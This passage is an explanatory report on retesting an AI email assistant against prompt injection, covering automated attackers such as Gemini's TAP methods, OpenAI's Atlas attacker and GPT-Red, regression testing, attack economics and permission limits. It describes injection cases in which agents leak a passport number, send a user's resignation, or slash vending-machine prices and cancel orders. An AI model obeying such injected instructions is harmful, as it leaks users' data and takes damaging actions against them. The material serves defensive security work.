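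Differences this large are a good reason to consult such figures before choosing a model for the email assistant. The assistant itself still needs to be tested, because its risk also depends on the filter, the permissions and the address book. The same kind of reporting would improve the penetration test. For attacks from strangers, the testers can report no successes in 300 attempts, the kinds of attack they tried, the hours they spent and what they knew about the system, rather than writing that the assistant "resisted". For the attack from inside the address book, they can report four successes in 50 attempts and which attempt succeeded first. The developer can then compare the effort with what a thief would gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this comparison, since the practical aim of security is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

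## Testing again as systems and attacks change

The testers' report describes the email assistant as it was during their two weeks of testing. Suppose that three months later, the language model's supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The developer also lets the assistant read and edit the user's calendar, and a colleague raises the filter's threshold because users complained about missing mail. Any of these changes could allow an attack that failed during testing to succeed.

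### How a result goes out of date

A newer model isn't necessarily harder to attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became far more capable, but their robustness did not improve as much. Some became easier to attack, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's. As Jain and colleagues found, inputs that work against one model often fail against another, so an attack that failed against the old model may work against its replacement.

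Changes to the system around the model matter too. Adding a calendar exposes the assistant to another source of untrusted text, because outsiders can send invitations. It also creates another way for data to leak, since everyone invited to a meeting can read its description. The developer's list of approved email recipients doesn't prevent this, because the assistant doesn't send any mail.

Attackers find new methods even if the system stays the same. Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude operate web pages for the user, is a rough example. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its first safeguards for the extension cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. For browser-specific attacks, such as instructions in hidden form fields, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

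In November, Anthropic retested the original safeguards alongside improved ones. This time the attacker was a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work, and it made 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
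| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August, the original safeguards stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but in November they stopped less than a quarter. The tests used different attacks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but anyone still relying on the August figure would have overestimated the protection. The improved safeguards did much better, but the program used known techniques, so these figures will also go out of date.

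### From a new attack to a repaired assistant

Suppose the developer runs an automated attacker against a copy of the assistant every week. A language model writes a meeting invitation from an outsider, observes how the assistant responds, and revises the invitation. One night it succeeds. When the simulated user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, the assistant copies a line from a private file into the description of the outsider's meeting. (The attack and its numbers are invented.)

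The developer first confirms the finding by checking that the line is visible from the outsider's account and repeating the attack 50 times. The attack succeeds nine times, or 18%.

She can make the repair in several places. She can retrain the filter on this invitation and some rewordings of it. She can't retrain the model, which belongs to another company, but she can report the attack to that company and add a warning to her own instructions. She can also change a permission so that the assistant can't edit any event that outsiders can read. Retraining the filter and adding the warning make this attack, and perhaps similar ones, less likely to work. The permission change stops every attack that relies on editing a shared event, however the attacker words it, but users can no longer have the assistant edit those events.

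Next, she keeps the attack as a regression test, a check that an old fault hasn't come back. A single rerun would prove little, because an attack that works 18% of the time will usually fail on any one attempt, even if nobody has repaired anything. If it still works at that rate, 16 reruns have about a 96% chance of producing at least one success. The permission is easier to test. A short program tries to edit one shared event, and the result is the same every time because no model is involved.

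If she trains the filter on all the variants she has saved, she can't use them to test whether it learned anything more general. To deal with this problem, OpenAI divided a set of attacks by strength, then trained its model GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

A retrained filter may also block more harmless mail. In a talk abstract published by SecWest, which runs security conferences, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a rule to limit this. A retrained classifier replaces the old one only if recall doesn't fall and false positives stay within a fixed limit. He and his colleagues built their classifier to detect harmful prompts, so their work concerns jailbreaks more than prompt injection, but the method suits both. They had almost no real attacks to train on, so they generated artificial ones, sorted by the attacker's goal and the disguise used, and had an automated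 judge check the labels. AI agents now keep generating new attacks against the live classifier, and the team retrains it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. The abstract gives no figures, so it's unclear how well this works in practice.

Such a limit would be useful for the email assistant. If retraining raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, a company that handles 100,000 emails a day would lose about 500 more harmless emails daily. The developer would probably miss this if she tested the filter on only 200 harmless emails, because she would expect two false alarms before the change and three after. With 10,000 harmless emails, she would expect 100 before and 150 after.

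Finally, she describes the repair to the automated attacker and has it attack the repaired assistant. A different invitation may succeed even if the saved one fails every time.

### When to test again, and what to measure

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends making attack tests part of the release process. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, she wants every model update, prompt change and agent reconfiguration to start a predefined set of attacks automatically. This is cheap enough to do often, but a predefined set is a static evaluation, so it mostly catches old problems that have returned. Some changes also call for a new search:

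| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Saved attacks, ordinary tasks and a new search |
| New wording in the developer's instructions | Saved attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New tool, permission or data source | A fresh count of paths, then a search aimed at the new ones |
| Retrained filter or different threshold | Saved attacks, harmless mail and a search against the new filter |
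| New setting in a connected program | Tests of every permission that depends on it |
| Newly published kind of attack | A search that starts from that kind |

The developer can easily overlook changes to connected programs when deciding whether to test again. In the penetration test, the assistant's weakness came from a mail program setting that added people to the address book. She should also schedule a test every few months, even if she has changed nothing, because attackers will have learned more in the meantime.

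The share of saved attacks that fail is a poor measure of progress because it tends towards 100% as the team fixes the weakness behind each one. The number of new attacks found is also ambiguous, since it rises if the assistant gets worse or if the search gets better. A more informative test gives an adaptive attacker the same budget each time and records the share of goals it reaches and how many attempts its first success takes. The developer should also track false positives and completed tasks, because, as OpenAI points out, a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. The time from finding an attack to delivering the fix to users is also a useful measure.

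### Automated attackers at the AI companies

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how much the choice of test matters. The team simulated users who asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. A private detail, such as a passport number, appeared earlier in each conversation, and an attack succeeded if Gemini used its email or calendar tool to send that detail to the attacker. The team used automated attacks to search for injections that would work across many unseen conversations.

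The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. On 1,799 saved prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

When the automated attackers developed new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one obtained the passport number in 53.6% of conversations with the email tool and 94.6% with the calendar tool. The training had included attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain the difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without this second test.

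OpenAI built a similar attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes it as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't observe the agent's reasoning.

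In one case, the attacker wrote an email that the browser agent found while drafting an out-of-office reply, which led the agent to send the user's resignation to her chief executive instead. The attacker also found a new class of injections that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In response, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, gave it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

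Anthropic trains its models on injections in simulated web pages and uses classifiers to scan the untrusted text they read. In November 2025, it still considered human researchers consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved the most among its tests of agent safety.

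In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, the successor to its Atlas attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and a defending model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and attacks that break these rules earn no reward. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

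On scenarios from a public contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human participants. The comparison favours GPT-Red because it could practise on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without practising, and much better when it could practise. OpenAI also notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

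GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation, then made the real agent cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

### Does a repair raise the cost of the next attack?

In NIST's announcement of his proof, Vassilev advises red teams to search constantly for new attacks, developers to update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". In his preprint, he argues that updates make attacks harder because prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

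Blocking one prompt doesn't necessarily make the next working one harder to find. If an attacker can replace a blocked email with a reworded one in an hour, the defender may have to make repairs forever without making attacks much harder. Vassilev wants attacks on AI systems to require resources comparable to those needed for conventional software, where finding an unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state. But his own argument that there are limitless ways to hide an intention in language is a reason to doubt that this will happen. Neither his preprint nor the announcement contains measurements of the resources attackers need.

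In the Gemini study, Shi and colleagues recorded how many times each attack program queried the model before finding its best injection. TAP uses a language model to write many versions of an injection and drops the weak ones. The actor-critic method uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help. The success rates are the shares of conversations in which the best injection obtained the passport number.

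| Method and tool | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Queries | Success, Gemini 2.5 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 2,700 | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 4,320 | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Actor-critic, email | 66.2% | 540 | 40.8% | 1,560 |
| Actor-critic, calendar | 96.8% | 16,740 | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Beam search, email | 74.8% | 12,519 | 4.2% | 12,519 |
| Beam search, calendar | 98.6% | 125,188 | 0% | No success |

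Success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and beam search nearly stopped working. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still worked in 94.6% of conversations with the calendar tool, using half as many queries as before. With the email tool, TAP's success rate fell by nearly half, so an attacker would have to target about twice as many people for the same return. A highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop, by Shi and colleagues' estimate, and even several times that amount would deter few thieves.

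These figures are imperfect measures of the effort an attack takes. The query counts are for each program's best injection, so they don't show how many queries it takes to reach a given success rate. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which Shi and colleagues think probably made the reductions smaller, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

The evidence from GPT-Red is more favourable to Vassilev. During training, its success rate against a defending model repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered when GPT-Red found another. The defenders improved fairly steadily on attacks left out of their training, so at least some repairs stopped more than known attacks. The later strategies tended to be more complex. One of them, the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues discovered independently, worked more than 95% of the time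 against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

How far the improvement extends depends on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 in scenarios left out of training. On other sets of attacks left out of training, including the strongest ones, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. OpenAI describes robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images or several rounds of conversation.

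Anthropic's results for the same model are less encouraging. According to figures quoted by Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 4% is a rate per attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the 20.0%. But the rate barely changed between the two models in Anthropic's results, whereas OpenAI reports clear gains from each model to the next when GPT-Red is the attacker. Anthropic is a competitor, and the comparison covers only the latest step in training, because OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. Still, it suggests that training against one attacker, even a very good one, may do little against attacks from another source. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a security company's claim that retraining can cut attack success from about 99% to near zero, but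 that claim would also need to be tested with new attacks.

A repair can therefore raise the cost of related attacks, sometimes considerably, but there is no good evidence yet that it raises the cost of the cheapest remaining attack beyond what attackers can afford. Cost also matters only in relation to what the attacker expects to gain. An attack is profitable if

N × s × v > C

where N is the number of people it reaches before the repair, s is its success rate, v is the value of each success, and C is the cost of developing and sending it. Suppose an injection costs $10 and reaches 1,000 inboxes, works half the time, and yields documents worth $5 each. The attacker gains $2,500, so testing alone would have to make the injection 250 times as expensive before he lost money. If a better filter cuts the success rate to 1%, he still gains $50.

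Fast repairs reduce N, which is a good reason to measure how long they take. A lower N helps against mass attacks, but it won't protect a finance director if a thief is prepared to spend $10,000 on her mailbox alone. Vassilev's advice about limiting damage corresponds to reducing v, and restricting permissions is the most direct way to do that.

### The cost of removing a permission

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare an AI agent to a customer service worker. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the company limits the refunds he can give. Shadwell and Spânu argue that the most effective injections now resemble this kind of deception, and that input filters usually miss them because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. They therefore recommend giving an AI agent the limits that a person in the same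 job would have.

The vending machine had such a limit, which kept the agent from setting a price below $0.50. A rule against selling any item below cost would have prevented most of the loss from GPT-Red's price changes, and a programmer could write and test it in an afternoon.

Suppose the developer spends two days stopping the email assistant from editing events that outsiders can read, then adds a test that runs in seconds with every release. Two testers working for two weeks every quarter would use 16 weeks of labour a year, and they might still miss a version of the calendar attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the testers examine the whole assistant while the restriction blocks one path. But most of the work on the restriction is done once, while the testing has to be repeated every year.

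The permission change means that users must now edit shared events themselves. The developer can estimate how much this will inconvenience them from the assistant's records. If the assistant edits shared events only a few times a week, few people will miss the feature. If people use it all day, she could make the assistant ask for approval instead. ChatGPT does something similar when it is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. Asking for approval works only if the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

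Users can also restrict permissions for a single task. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas without logging in when a task doesn't require it, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to take whatever action their emails need. Shi and colleagues tested a milder restriction, a warning that tells Gemini not to reveal private information after it has read untrusted text. With the warning, TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The model may still ignore the warning, since it is only text, and the warning could stop the assistant from sharing details the user wants to share. Shi and colleagues also suspect the warning works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one action, than it would against longer attacks.

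Some permissions are too useful to remove. The email assistant has to read strangers' mail and reply to some of it, so the developer will need to keep testing what a stranger can do through those two permissions.
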